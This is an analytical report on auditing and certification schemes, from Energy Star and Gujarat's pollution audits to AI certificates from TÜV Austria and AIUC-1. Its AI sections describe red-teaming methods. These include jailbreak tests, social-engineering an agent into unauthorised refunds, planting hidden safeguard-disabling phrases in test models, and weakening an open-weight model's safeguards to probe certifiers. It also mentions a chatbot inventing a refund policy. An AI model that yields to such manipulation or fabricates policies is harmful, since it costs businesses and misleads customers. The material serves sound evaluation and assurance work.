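EPA already had reforms in progress when GAO published its results. New certification rules took effect on January 1, 2011, according to GAO's *Energy Star* (2011), and EPA had received about 10,000 new product submissions by May. Under EPA's *Third-Party Certification* rules, a recognised laboratory must test each product and a recognised certification body must review the results before the product can carry the label.

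Certifiers must also retest some of the models they have approved, a requirement that the Department of Energy (DOE, 2013) dates to the same reform. EPA's *ENERGY STAR Verification Testing by Product Category* sets the minimum at 10% of models a year for many product types. EPA can nominate up to half of the models to be tested, and the certifier picks the rest at random. Under the *ENERGY STAR Verification Testing Supplement* (2011), certifiers normally buy the units in shops and send them to a third-party laboratory. If a product is made to order or too expensive to buy, they may instead take a unit from the production line and watch the manufacturer test it. Certifiers must report any failure to EPA within two business days.

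If all models were drawn at random, a falsely labelled product would have a 10% chance of a retest each year, and a 27% chance of at least one in three years (1 − 0.9³). Whether that deters cheating depends on the consequences of failing. EPA's nominations raise the chance of a retest for products that look suspicious. They also limit a conflict of interest, since a certifier that finds a failure may expose its own earlier mistake.

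In 2023 certifiers retested 1,218 models and EPA disqualified 74, which EPA calls a compliance rate of 94% (EPA, 2024). This rate is rough because some of the 74 may have failed in an earlier year, and the tested models are not a random sample, since EPA can nominate up to half of them. Without a comparable rate from before 2011, we also can't tell from it how much the reform helped. But the disqualifications show that products still needed checks after certification, even though laboratories had tested them beforehand.

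### A trial that changed who chose and paid the auditor

Energy Star's reforms brought in independent testers, but independent testers can also distort their results. Gujarat had relied on outside auditors since 1996, when its High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure air and water pollution.

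The audit system already had many safeguards but still worked badly. The state's pollution regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify dishonest ones. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about $480 for an audit, at 50 rupees to the dollar, while a proper one cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant. For $480, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported. Schemes that rely mainly on licensing verifiers, which Connecticut's AI pilot also does, could have the same problem.

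The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 plants into a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A common fund paid the auditor a flat $900, enough for the work and a modest profit.
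- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same places, without warning the plant. Half of these repeat visits took place within ten days.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half of auditors received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

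Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took unannounced measurements at some plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

### What happened to the reports and to the pollution

Under the old system, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

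The reform cut this false compliance by about 80%, or 23 percentage points. It also narrowed the average gap between reported and measured pollution by about 70%. Some false reporting remained, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings at reformed plants fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the reformed plants. The reform therefore changed how firms reported, rather than simply attracting more honest firms, so the old arrangement probably explains much of the earlier inaccuracy.

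About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that average pollution was also lower at the reformed plants than at the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings spread around their average). For organic pollution in untreated waste water, a reduction of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The effect on air pollution was small and not statistically significant.

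The average also depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell from 0.21 to 0.11. They argue that the extreme readings were real, partly because those plants had long records of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions. The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its responses to readings over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of its responses to readings up to one and a half times the limit. Plants cut their pollution where an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. An honest AI audit would similarly change little if customers, insurers and regulators ignored a bad result.

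### Four measures that the trial could not separate

Every plant in the reform group received the whole package because there were too few plants to test the parts separately, so the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the money and invent the readings. If plants still choose their auditors, repeat measurements give auditors only a weak incentive to report accurately, because a reputation for leniency brings in business. A randomly assigned auditor cannot do the work if the fee doesn't cover its cost.

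Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. But the bonus began at all the reformed plants at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300, but call these estimates far from definitive. They also warn that the effect could fade if the people doing the repeat measurements began to collude with the auditors. The trial would not prove that an AI scheme would work if the scheme adopted only part of the trial's design, such as the common fund.

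### Who could pay AI auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) raises the same worry about audits of companies that develop the most capable AI systems. Organisations that assess these systems currently get their funding from philanthropy and from AI companies. The paper warns that when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate, audits can turn into "rubber stamping", as happened in finance before the 2008 crisis. Making payment independent of the result is not enough, because an auditor may still hope for the next contract.

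The alternatives in the paper's appendix on "auditee pays" models include payment by insurers, a common fund run by a regulator, contributions from business customers in high-stakes fields, and a levy collected by an industry body. Brundage and colleagues are most interested in insurers and regulators, who benefit from accurate results. But they find too little evidence to recommend one model and call for urgent research, with progress by the end of 2026. They require payment from someone other than the developer only at the third of their four assurance levels, which they consider very difficult to reach today. Developers would therefore still pay for most audits in the near term, which is the arrangement the paper criticises.

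A common fund to pay for audits is probably the easiest part of the Gujarat package to copy. If 20 audits a year cost $500,000 each and the developers involved had combined revenue of $50 billion, a levy of 0.02% of revenue would raise the $10 million needed. Somebody would need the power to collect the levy, because a voluntary fund would lose any developer who expected a bad report.

### Few testers and secret models

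Random assignment works best with many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, and they all measured the same pollutants with standard methods. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR, one of the best-known groups, had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Evaluators also specialise, Apollo in deception by AI models and SecureBio in biological risks, so random assignment could easily send the wrong team.

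Many of the available experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. In finance, common rules treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees as a threat to independence. With so few frontier developers, an AI auditor may find it hard to keep each client's share of its fees below that limit.

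A workable compromise would be to choose a team at random from those that are qualified for a particular test and have no conflicts of interest. If there were three such teams, a developer could not pick the most lenient one, and each team would know that a harsh report would not hurt its chances of getting the next assignment. Random assignment would not help if only one team were qualified.

Secrecy gives developers leverage over their testers that Gujarat's plants did not have over their assigned auditors. A developer decides who sees an unreleased model, usually under a confidential contract, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Testers who want access to the next model may soften their criticism even if someone else pays them. A common fund must therefore come with a right of access for testers, so that a developer cannot exclude a team because it disliked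 their last report.

Developers also have legitimate reasons for caution. If a model's internal parameters leaked, a competitor could gain years of work, and an auditor who serves several developers could pass information from one to another. Brundage and colleagues propose secure test environments that protect the developer's secrets and hide the auditor's tests from the developer. The non-profit OpenMined has tried such a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models not in commercial use.

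### Repeat tests, planted flaws and covert submissions

AI audits are harder to check than pollution readings. If an auditor reports 100 milligrams and a college measures 300 at the same pipe a week later, the auditor needs to explain the difference. But a red team that misses a serious flaw another team finds may simply have been unlucky.

Suppose every system has one serious flaw, which a diligent team finds 70% of the time and a careless team 20% of the time. A diligent second team then repeats each test. If the first team was diligent, the second will find a flaw it missed in 21% of cases (0.3 × 0.7), compared with 56% if the first team was careless (0.8 × 0.7). One such case is weak evidence of carelessness, but over 20 repeat tests, a diligent team should have about four misses exposed and a careless one about eleven.

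A team that audits 15 systems a year and has a fifth of them repeated would need almost seven years to collect 20 repeat tests. Gujarat's auditors produced more data because each visit gave readings for several pollutants. A scheme for AI would probably have to repeat every audit, which would cut the wait to 16 months and, in the levy example, double the charge to 0.04%. The developer would also have to preserve the version that the first team tested, because an update between the two tests would make the results impossible to compare. The second team should not compete for the same work. Gujarat used engineering colleges that never audited the plants in the trial, and a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute could play that role for AI.

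Pay for accuracy is the hardest part of the Gujarat experiment to apply to AI testing, because nobody knows how many flaws a real system contains. A bonus for each flaw found would encourage testers to report trivial ones. A fund could instead plant known flaws in a test model, such as ten hidden phrases that switch off its safeguards, and pay teams according to how many they find. Skill at finding planted flaws may differ from skill at finding natural ones, but finding only two of the ten would still cast doubt on a team's clean reports for other systems.

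The same method would allow covert tests of certifiers, like GAO's test of Energy Star, which passed 15 of the 17 imaginary products on which it reached a decision. Investigators could set up a small company, take an open-weight model, weaken its safeguards and apply for a certificate. Repeated attempts would show how often the certifier passes a fragile system, and therefore whether its mark can separate strong systems from weak ones. This would work for certificates aimed at ordinary AI products but not for frontier models, because every auditor knows the few companies that build them.

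Just as Energy Star buys products from shops to test, an auditor could open an ordinary customer account and check that the model on sale behaves like the certified one. Brundage and colleagues mention an early tool, stampr-AI, that looks for changes in a model's "fingerprint" through its public interface. For a tougher check, the auditor could attack the product as a malicious customer might, without special treatment from the developer. Developers' terms of use often forbid this, so the paper recommends legal protection for researchers and auditors who test in good faith.

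## The TÜV Austria certificate: what a sample of tests can show

An honest auditor can still run too few tests to support the claim on a certificate. TÜV Austria, an inspection and certification company, tries to prevent this with TRUSTED AI, a voluntary certificate for AI systems that do a particular job. To earn it, the developer must use a statistical test to show that the system works well enough in the conditions where customers will use it.

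TÜV Austria began this work in 2019 with the machine-learning institute at Johannes Kepler University Linz, and they published a first audit catalogue in 2021. The Software Competence Center Hagenberg joined them in 2022, and the joint venture TRUSTIFAI followed in 2023. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025) describe the catalogue's second edition in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*. They work for TÜV Austria and its partners, so their account is not independent.

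### How a system earns the certificate

The developer first defines the application domain, meaning the situations the system is built for. The definition covers the intended use, the technical requirements for inputs (such as camera resolution) and a procedure that an outsider could repeat to draw random samples.

The sampling procedure can change what a score means. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% are red. If testers pick parts at random from production, a system can score 80% by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If they pick equal numbers of each colour, a system must judge at least 60% of the red parts correctly to score 80%.

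Next, the developer sets minimum performance requirements based on the harm that errors could cause. TÜV Austria sets no common minimum, and the acceptable remaining risk depends partly on what the developer is willing to bear. Buyers therefore need to see the minimum as well as the certificate, because two certified systems may have met quite different minimums, much as two products with the same Common Criteria level could have had different security claims.

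The system then has to beat the minimum by more than luck would explain. Suppose the minimum is 90% accuracy. A system that gets 94 out of 100 samples right does not pass, because one with a true accuracy of 90% would do at least that well 11.7% of the time. A system that gets 188 out of 200 right has the same score but passes, because one with a true accuracy of 90% would do at least that well only 3.2% of the time, which is below the usual limit of 5%.

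The test samples must be new to the developer. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, argue that testers should draw them at random after training. They reject fixed test sets for certification because nobody can rule out that information about the questions has reached the training process. This risk remains even with AILuminate's secret prompts.

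Auditors also check the documentation of the system's whole life cycle in 13 areas, from the business case to monitoring and failure handling. Other parts of the catalogue cover secure software, ethics and data privacy.

Companies commission the assessment themselves, so this is an auditee-pays model. In the press release *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (APA-OTS, 2026), TRUSTIFAI offers them the whole process, from a first gap analysis to certification by TÜV Austria. As with TrustArc's certificate, the organisation that helps a client prepare has ties to the one that decides whether the client passes.

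The scheme had no accreditation when Schweighofer and colleagues described it. Outsiders also have trouble seeing what it requires. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which introduced the first catalogue, said the requirements would be public and available by email on request. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) objected that the public still could not access the catalogue, so other auditors could not use it directly.

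### Mistakes the auditors found

Several of the mistakes that TÜV Austria's auditors report would make a system look better than it was. One group involves data leakage, in which information about the test data gets into training. Some developers had put images from the same video sequence into both the training and the test data. Others had adjusted the whole data set before splitting it, so the training data already reflected the test data.

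Schweighofer and colleagues illustrate leakage with a well-known research system for detecting pneumonia. Its developers had 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients and split the images at random into training and test sets, so X-rays of the same patient appeared in both. The model could recognise patients instead of the disease. When the researchers corrected the split, the model's performance fell.

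The auditors also found vague or unrealistic application domains. One system was meant for use across Europe but had been trained and tested only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. For another system, the developer had imitated certain operating conditions with image filters and never tested it in the real ones. Other problems were test sets that were too small and risk assessments that ignored users who might attack the system.

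A buyer who sees only the final score can't detect any of this, which is a good reason to have a third party inspect the developer's process as well as the results. Fresz, Brajovic and Huber (2025) reached a similar view from two studies of practitioners. They expect AI certification to rely mainly on analysing how developers build their systems.

### How many clean tests support a claim

For systems that should almost never fail, a simple formula relates the number of tests to the failure rate they can rule out. If a system fails on a share *p* of randomly drawn inputs, it passes *n* independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for *p* gives *p* = 1 − δ^(1/*n*), or approximately ln(1/δ)/*n*. After *n* tests without a failure, the tester can say with confidence 1 − δ that the failure rate is below this figure.

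For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the bound is 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the tester can claim a failure rate below 0.1%. A system with a failure rate of 0.1% or more would pass all 3,000 tests at most 5% of the time.

The table assumes a price of $10 per test, including the work of checking the answer.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Tests needed with no failures | Cost | Tests needed with one failure |
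|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on less than 1% of inputs | 300 | $3,000 | 475 |
| Less than 0.1% | 3,000 | $30,000 | 4,750 |
| Less than 0.05% | 6,000 | $60,000 | 9,500 |
| Less than 0.01% | 30,000 | $300,000 | 47,500 |

Halving the bound takes twice as many tests. A certificate that states the bound rewards both effort and results, because a developer can claim "less than 0.01%" only by running a long test with a system that passes it. A developer who runs 300 tests can claim only "less than 1%", even if the system is just as good.

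The test also separates strong systems from weak ones in the way Spence described. A system that fails on 0.01% of inputs passes all 3,000 tests 74% of the time, so its developer needs an average of 1.35 attempts, or about $40,000. A system that fails on 0.1% needs 20 attempts, or $600,000. But systems that meet the claim by a smaller margin often don't pass. One that fails on 0.05% of inputs still meets the claim comfortably, yet has only a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. Its developer can make the system more robust or pay for a larger test that allows a few failures.

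These figures assume independent samples from the stated domain, so 3,000 slight rewordings of one question do not count as 3,000 tests. Customers may also change how they use a system. According to Schweighofer and colleagues, the error rate can then rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, a measure of how far two distributions differ. If 1% of requests are now of a kind the test never covered, a failure rate below 0.1% could rise to about 1.1%.

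A more common difficulty is that developers update their models. The statistical result holds only for the exact version the auditors tested, and each retest after an update is another chance for an inadequate version to pass by luck. If a developer submits 20 inadequate versions and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

One of the paper's remedies, the fallback procedure, divides a single 5% allowance for error among planned updates. With five updates and equal shares, the auditors test the first at 1%, which raises the number of clean tests needed for "less than 0.1%" from 3,000 to about 4,600. If the first update passes, its share carries over and they test the second at 2%; otherwise they test the second at 1%. The certificate keeps its meaning, but developers who update often have to pay for more testing.

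### Why random tests do not stop an attacker

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in response to one request in 100,000. It has a 97% chance of passing 3,000 random tests, and the claim that its failure rate is "less than 0.1%" is true. But an attacker who finds a request that works can keep sending it, and the chatbot will fail every time. The formula's bound applies to ordinary users, whose requests resemble the sample, but not to attackers, who search for the worst input.

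Nessler and colleagues rank protection against attacks second to good performance on random samples. That order makes sense for a machine that inspects metal parts in a factory, but much less sense for a public chatbot.

The TÜV Austria catalogue covers one type of attack, in which somebody makes small changes to an input, such as a picture, to cause a wrong answer. The developer must assess possible attacks and defences and test the model with up-to-date attack programs. Schweighofer and colleagues leave poisoned training data, privacy attacks and misuse for future work. Misuse includes the jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI look for, so a buyer could not learn from this certificate how well a chatbot resists them.

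### Formal guarantees and tests against a named attack

A formal robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change up to a stated size to one particular input will alter the system's answer, whichever attack program somebody uses. *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes three families of certification methods, including two that work only for certain model designs. One follows the whole set of permitted changes through the model's layers and also requires access to the model's internals. The other limits how sharply the output can respond to a change in the input.

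The third method, randomised smoothing, works with any design. The system adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and gives the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and that answer has probability *p*, no change smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, the limit is 0.32 on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, so a change at the limit, spread evenly, would alter each by less than 0.001. A sticker covering part of the picture could easily exceed the limit.

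Text is even harder, because a size limit requires a sensible measure of distance between inputs, and a jailbreak may rewrite a request completely. Fresz and colleagues conclude that formal verification can help developers build safe systems but is not a comprehensive solution.

PROSAC makes a more modest claim, about how often one specified attack succeeds. The tester fixes the attack program and the maximum change to each picture, then searches for the program's most damaging settings. The attack succeeds if the model classifies the original picture correctly but the altered one incorrectly. Feng and colleagues used 1,000 pictures to test whether the attack would succeed on less than 10% of all pictures, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model. By their formula, a model passes if the attack, at its most damaging settings, succeeds on no more than about 80 of the 1,000.

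PROSAC tested its method on nine image classifiers. Larger models generally resisted attacks better than smaller ones, and models trained to resist attacks did better still but classified ordinary pictures less accurately. A PROSAC-style certificate could reward developers for that extra training, which an ordinary accuracy score would penalise.

The result covers only one attack program and one size of change, just as a safe's rating covers only the tools used to test it. A new attack program requires a new test. The method limits the chance of passing an unsafe model, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it may reject safe models. A failure rate of nearly 10% would also be far too high for many uses.

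A similar test for chatbots could use 3,000 randomly drawn harmful requests and give a fixed jailbreak program 100 tries at each. If the program failed on all of them, the developer could claim that it succeeds on less than 0.1% of such requests. The claim would hold only until attackers had a better program.

### The German debate about a seal for chatbots

Several separate companies use the name TÜV, which German drivers know from the inspection sticker on their number plates. Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Wie gut KI ist* (2026) asked in September whether ChatGPT and similar products would ever get such a sticker. Earlier that month, Tageblatt's *Soll Vertrauen stärken* (2026) reported that TÜV was planning a certificate to help people judge whether an AI system's answers are right and whether they can safely give it sensitive data.

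According to *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, a statement from the trade association TÜV-Verband, the programme that the TÜV companies presented on November 26 will begin regular operation in 2027 and certify AI systems in a specific use rather than in general. The pilot partners were the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege. The association also cites a survey in which 73% of respondents called voluntary AI certificates and seals from independent bodies important. However, the association's members sell such certificates, and respondents could call them important without having to pay for one.

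The focus on specific uses follows from the need for random samples. Testers can sample scratched metal parts at random, but nobody has defined the full range of things people ask a general chatbot. Schweighofer and colleagues list the assessment of general models without a specific intended use as future work. Responding to a security incident during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model, Thomas Doms of TRUSTIFAI says in TÜV AUSTRIA's *Cybersecurity Incident During AI Evaluation Highlights the Importance of Independent AI Assurance* (2026) that testing a model alone is no longer enough, because the tools and permissions a company gives it also create risks.

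A seal also could not guarantee that a chatbot's answers are always right. TÜV NORD's *deceptive know it alls* says that developers cannot completely rule out invented answers, and TÜV NORD's testers aim to make them less likely.

Some companies are acting before the joint programme is in place. TRUSTIFAI's managing director, Michael Weberberger, said in September that businesses could already get their systems certified. TÜV Saarland's *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025) advertises a seal for "tested AI applications". Another group, which includes TÜV AI.Lab and PwC Germany, is developing a voluntary minimum standard, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments*. Buyers may therefore see the TÜV name on certificates with different requirements. A certificate for a care-advice chatbot would be easier to compare with others if it gave the use, the version, the number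 of tests and the resulting bound on the error rate, such as "wrong on less than 1% of questions about care benefits".

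## AIUC-1: a certificate for AI agents tied to repeated testing and insurance

TÜV Austria's certificate covers only the version its auditors tested, so every update may need a new test. AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, includes retests at least every three months. It applies to products such as customer-service agents that can issue refunds and coding agents that can run programs.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US start-up, launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) described the company's plan to offer a standard, audits against it, and insurance for harm that agents cause. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive and an early Anthropic employee, expected agents that passed the audits to get better insurance terms, as cars with airbags do. The founders cite UL, which insurers backed,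 as a model.

### From scoping to certificate

The developer first decides which agent to certify. According to Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, such as those that act most freely or have access to the most sensitive data (*What is AIUC-1?*, 2026). The certificate then covers only that agent.

AIUC next compares the agent with the standard, row by row, and estimates the work required and the price. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview from late 2025, Kvist said this could take as little as 24 hours. AIUC then helps the developer fill the gaps. AIUC's largest customer at the time needed only a few hours of engineers' time, but its smallest had two or three employees and needed hands-on help to build the required safeguards.

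Once the gaps are closed, AIUC attacks the agent with scenarios drawn from published research and from a database of real incidents, such as an Air Canada chatbot inventing a refund policy. The number of scenarios varies a lot. KPMG's agent went through more than 900 tests, and ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1* quotes the software company UiPath's figure of more than 2,000 risk scenarios. Some certifications have reportedly involved more than 5,000 simulations.

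AIUC usually runs several rounds of tests and lets the developer fix problems between them. According to Kvist, some kinds of attack succeed up to 25% of the time in the first round, and these rates often fall by 90% in later rounds.

An outside firm carries out the final audit. Sensiba, one of these firms, says the auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. AIUC uses the auditor's material and its own test results to decide whether to issue the certificate. Schellman, another audit firm, says the whole process takes most companies four to eight weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months.

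AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. The July 2026 edition has 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and effects on society. AIUC publishes the requirements and a log of changes, so outsiders can check what a certified company had to do. TÜV Austria's catalogue was much harder to obtain.

Quarterly tests are more frequent than those for most of the older marks, but AI products can change faster. A developer could switch an agent to a new model and run it for weeks before AIUC's next test. The standard requires the developer to decide which changes need formal approval, including a new model, a removed safeguard or a shift of about 10% in test performance, but the developer's own staff give that approval. A customer should ask which version the latest quarterly test covered.

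### One requirement, from rule to evidence

In July 2026 AIUC replied to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. Its *Response to Consultation* shows how the standard would deal with an agent that tries to pay an unauthorised refund. Under requirement D003, the developer must restrict what the agent can do with its tools, and under D004, outside experts must test those restrictions at least every three months.

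The right-hand column of the table applies AIUC's example to an imaginary online shop.

| Item | Evidence required | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| D003.1 | Settings that limit the agent to approved tools and check its requests | The refund tool rejects order numbers that belong to other customers |
| D003.2 | Limits on the rate or value of transactions | No refund may exceed $100 |
| D003.3 | Records of the agent's use of tools | A log lists every refund the agent attempted |
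| D003.4 (optional) | Human approval for sensitive actions | An employee confirms refunds above $50 |
| D004.1 | Independent tests of tool use | A tester poses as a manager and demands $900 |

The auditor checks the settings and logs, and AIUC runs the tests. Each can catch problems that the other would miss. An auditor who sees a $100 refund limit in the settings may be satisfied, but a tester might still talk the agent into paying nine refunds of $100 each. If a tester fails to get the $900, the auditor can check the settings and logs to see whether the limit stopped the payment or the agent happened to refuse, which the tester can't tell from the test alone.

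The report then sets out the criteria for passing, the failures, the repairs, the retest and the remaining risk. In AIUC's example, the customer, a bank or other financial institution, decides for itself whether that risk is acceptable.

AIUC's example does not specify a pass mark. Kvist describes the standard as largely about disclosure, because a hospital and a retailer can accept very different risks. Disclosure is sensible for a customer who reads the whole report, but two agents with the same certificate may have passed under different criteria, as with TÜV Austria's certificate. Human approval is also optional, so a certified agent may pay refunds that no employee has seen.

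The requirements on misuse in cyberattacks, or in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, are easier to meet on paper, because the developer must "implement or document" safeguards and the standard has no separate quarterly test for either kind of misuse. The standard does require third-party tests for adversarial attacks, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's role, invented facts, misuse of tools, and risks that customers define. A company that buys a refund agent will care most about these tested areas, while somebody worried about catastrophic misuse would learn less from the certificate.

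### What 5,000 clean runs would show

By the 3/*n* rule from the TÜV Austria example, if an agent had no failures in 5,000 independent random scenarios, we could be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.06%. The table also shows the bound for each kind of failure if the tests are spread evenly over ten kinds.

| Tests with no failures | Bound on the overall failure rate | Bound for each of ten kinds of failure |
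|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.33% | 3.3% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.6% |

The last column is the most relevant for a customer who cares mainly about refunds. Of 5,000 tests, only 500 might cover tool use, and the agent could still fail on up to 0.6% of tool-use scenarios.

Certified agents may still have failed some tests. A KPMG executive told CFO Dive that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities, but they may have found minor ones. If an attack still succeeds 2.5% of the time after repairs, 5,000 attempts would produce about 125 failures.

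Ordinary customers rarely try to trick an agent, so they would probably see fewer failures than the tests suggest. But as with TÜV Austria's random samples, the bound does not apply to attackers, who adapt their attempts to the agent's responses. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Kvist, raised this problem and cited the paper *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which human attackers got past every defence they faced. Kvist agreed that there was no clear point at which to stop testing. AIUC adds new attacks each quarter and lets the market determine how much assurance is worth buying.

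Retests can find much more if they use new attacks. Suppose a weakness shows up in one of every 20,000 varied attempts. One set of 5,000 tests has a 78% chance of missing it. Four quarterly sets with fresh scenarios reduce that chance to 37%, but four runs of the same scenarios may do little better than one. An attacker who makes 100,000 automated attempts would almost certainly find the weakness.

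The same point applies to the 90% improvement that Kvist reports. If AIUC repeats the first round's attacks after the developer has seen them, some of the improvement may come from blocking those particular attacks. A fairer measure would use attacks the developer had not seen.

### Faster sales

Developers pay an annual fee for the certificate, so this is another model in which the audited company pays for its own audit. Labenz suggested a price in five or six figures, depending on the product, and Kvist said that range was broadly correct.

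In return, the developer hopes to sell faster. Large companies put software suppliers through long security reviews, and AI agents raise questions that the usual forms don't cover. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, previously METR's chief operating officer, said large banks and technology companies ask suppliers for their AIUC-1 report to answer many of these questions at once. *Lovable’s answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd’s* (Stan, 2026) describes the same motive at Lovable, whose coding agent lets people without technical training build apps. Lovable had trouble getting procurement teams to approve those apps.

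Starting contracts slightly sooner could cover the cost of a certificate. In an invented example, a certificate costs $100,000 a year and each new contract brings in $10,000 of profit a month. The developer breaks even if ten contracts start one month earlier. Winning one contract it would otherwise have lost adds $120,000 of profit in a year. Start-ups might therefore pay for a certificate before any law requires it. It is unclear how much time the certificate saves, since the evidence comes mainly from AIUC and the companies it has certified.

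### Insurance as a reward for testing

Insurance offers a second reward. AIUC's founders say that ordinary business policies often don't mention AI, so neither the insurer nor the customer knows whether a policy covers an agent's mistakes. Insurers also lack the claims history they normally use to set a price, so AIUC proposes to give them test results instead.

Suppose swindlers try to trick the imaginary shop's refund agent 1,000 times a year, and each success costs $200. If repairs cut the success rate from 25% to 2.5%, the expected yearly loss falls from $50,000 to $5,000. An insurer that trusted the tests could then lower the yearly premium by up to $45,000, which would pay for almost half of a $100,000 certificate. For this shop's supplier, faster sales would probably matter more than cheaper insurance.

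The number of attempts is the least certain part of the estimate, because AIUC can measure how often an attack works but not how often people will try it. If someone posts a working trick online and attempts rise from 1,000 to 20,000, the repaired agent's expected loss rises to $100,000, twice the original figure for the unrepaired agent. Other insured agents may run on the same model, so the trick could lead to claims from many companies at once. AIUC urged the Financial Stability Board to have institutions and authorities track such shared dependencies.

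Insurers can protect themselves by capping what they pay. Kvist expected them to begin with risks that might cost millions or tens of millions of dollars and to accept larger ones as they gained confidence. He compared this with nuclear power in the United States, where, by his account, the government covers damage above about $15 billion. This kind of insurance would therefore not cover the largest harms from AI unless governments stepped in.

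A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the agent is insured. Stan reports that certification and insurance come together and that customers of certified agents are covered through Lloyd's of London, an insurance market. But the founders described them as two products, each with a yearly fee, and said many of the same companies want both. KPMG (2026) announced its certificate without mentioning a policy for its agent. Customers should therefore ask to see the policy, its limit and its exclusions. A policy with a $1 million limit would easily cover the shop's refund losses, but it might not cover a leak of a million customers' records.

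### Adoption and the link with SOC 2

By late 2026 the certificate had spread to several kinds of software. UiPath, which sells tools for automating office work, and ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, obtained it. Fieldguide (2026), whose agents work for audit and advisory firms, announced its certificate in May, and Lovable followed in August. KPMG obtained one for an agent that interviews KPMG staff and records their expertise. KPMG's announcement also lists Harvey, Cursor and Fin among the certified companies and products. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported the certification of a financial operations platform on November 18.

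Many of these companies advertise that they were the first of their kind to get the certificate. ElevenLabs was the first in voice AI, Fieldguide in audit and advisory, Lovable among coding agent platforms, KPMG among the Big Four accounting firms and BlackLine in agentic financial operations. Being first is valuable only until rivals get the certificate too. Customers choosing between two certified coding agents, such as Lovable's and Cursor's, then have to compare the reports.

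KPMG is more cautious about the certificate than the firm's announcement might suggest. Aisha Tahirkheli, a KPMG principal responsible for the ethical use of AI, told CFO Dive that the certificate was "evidence of rigor" but did not give immunity from risk. She also said not every agent needs one, and the amount of testing should depend on what the agent can do and whom it could harm.

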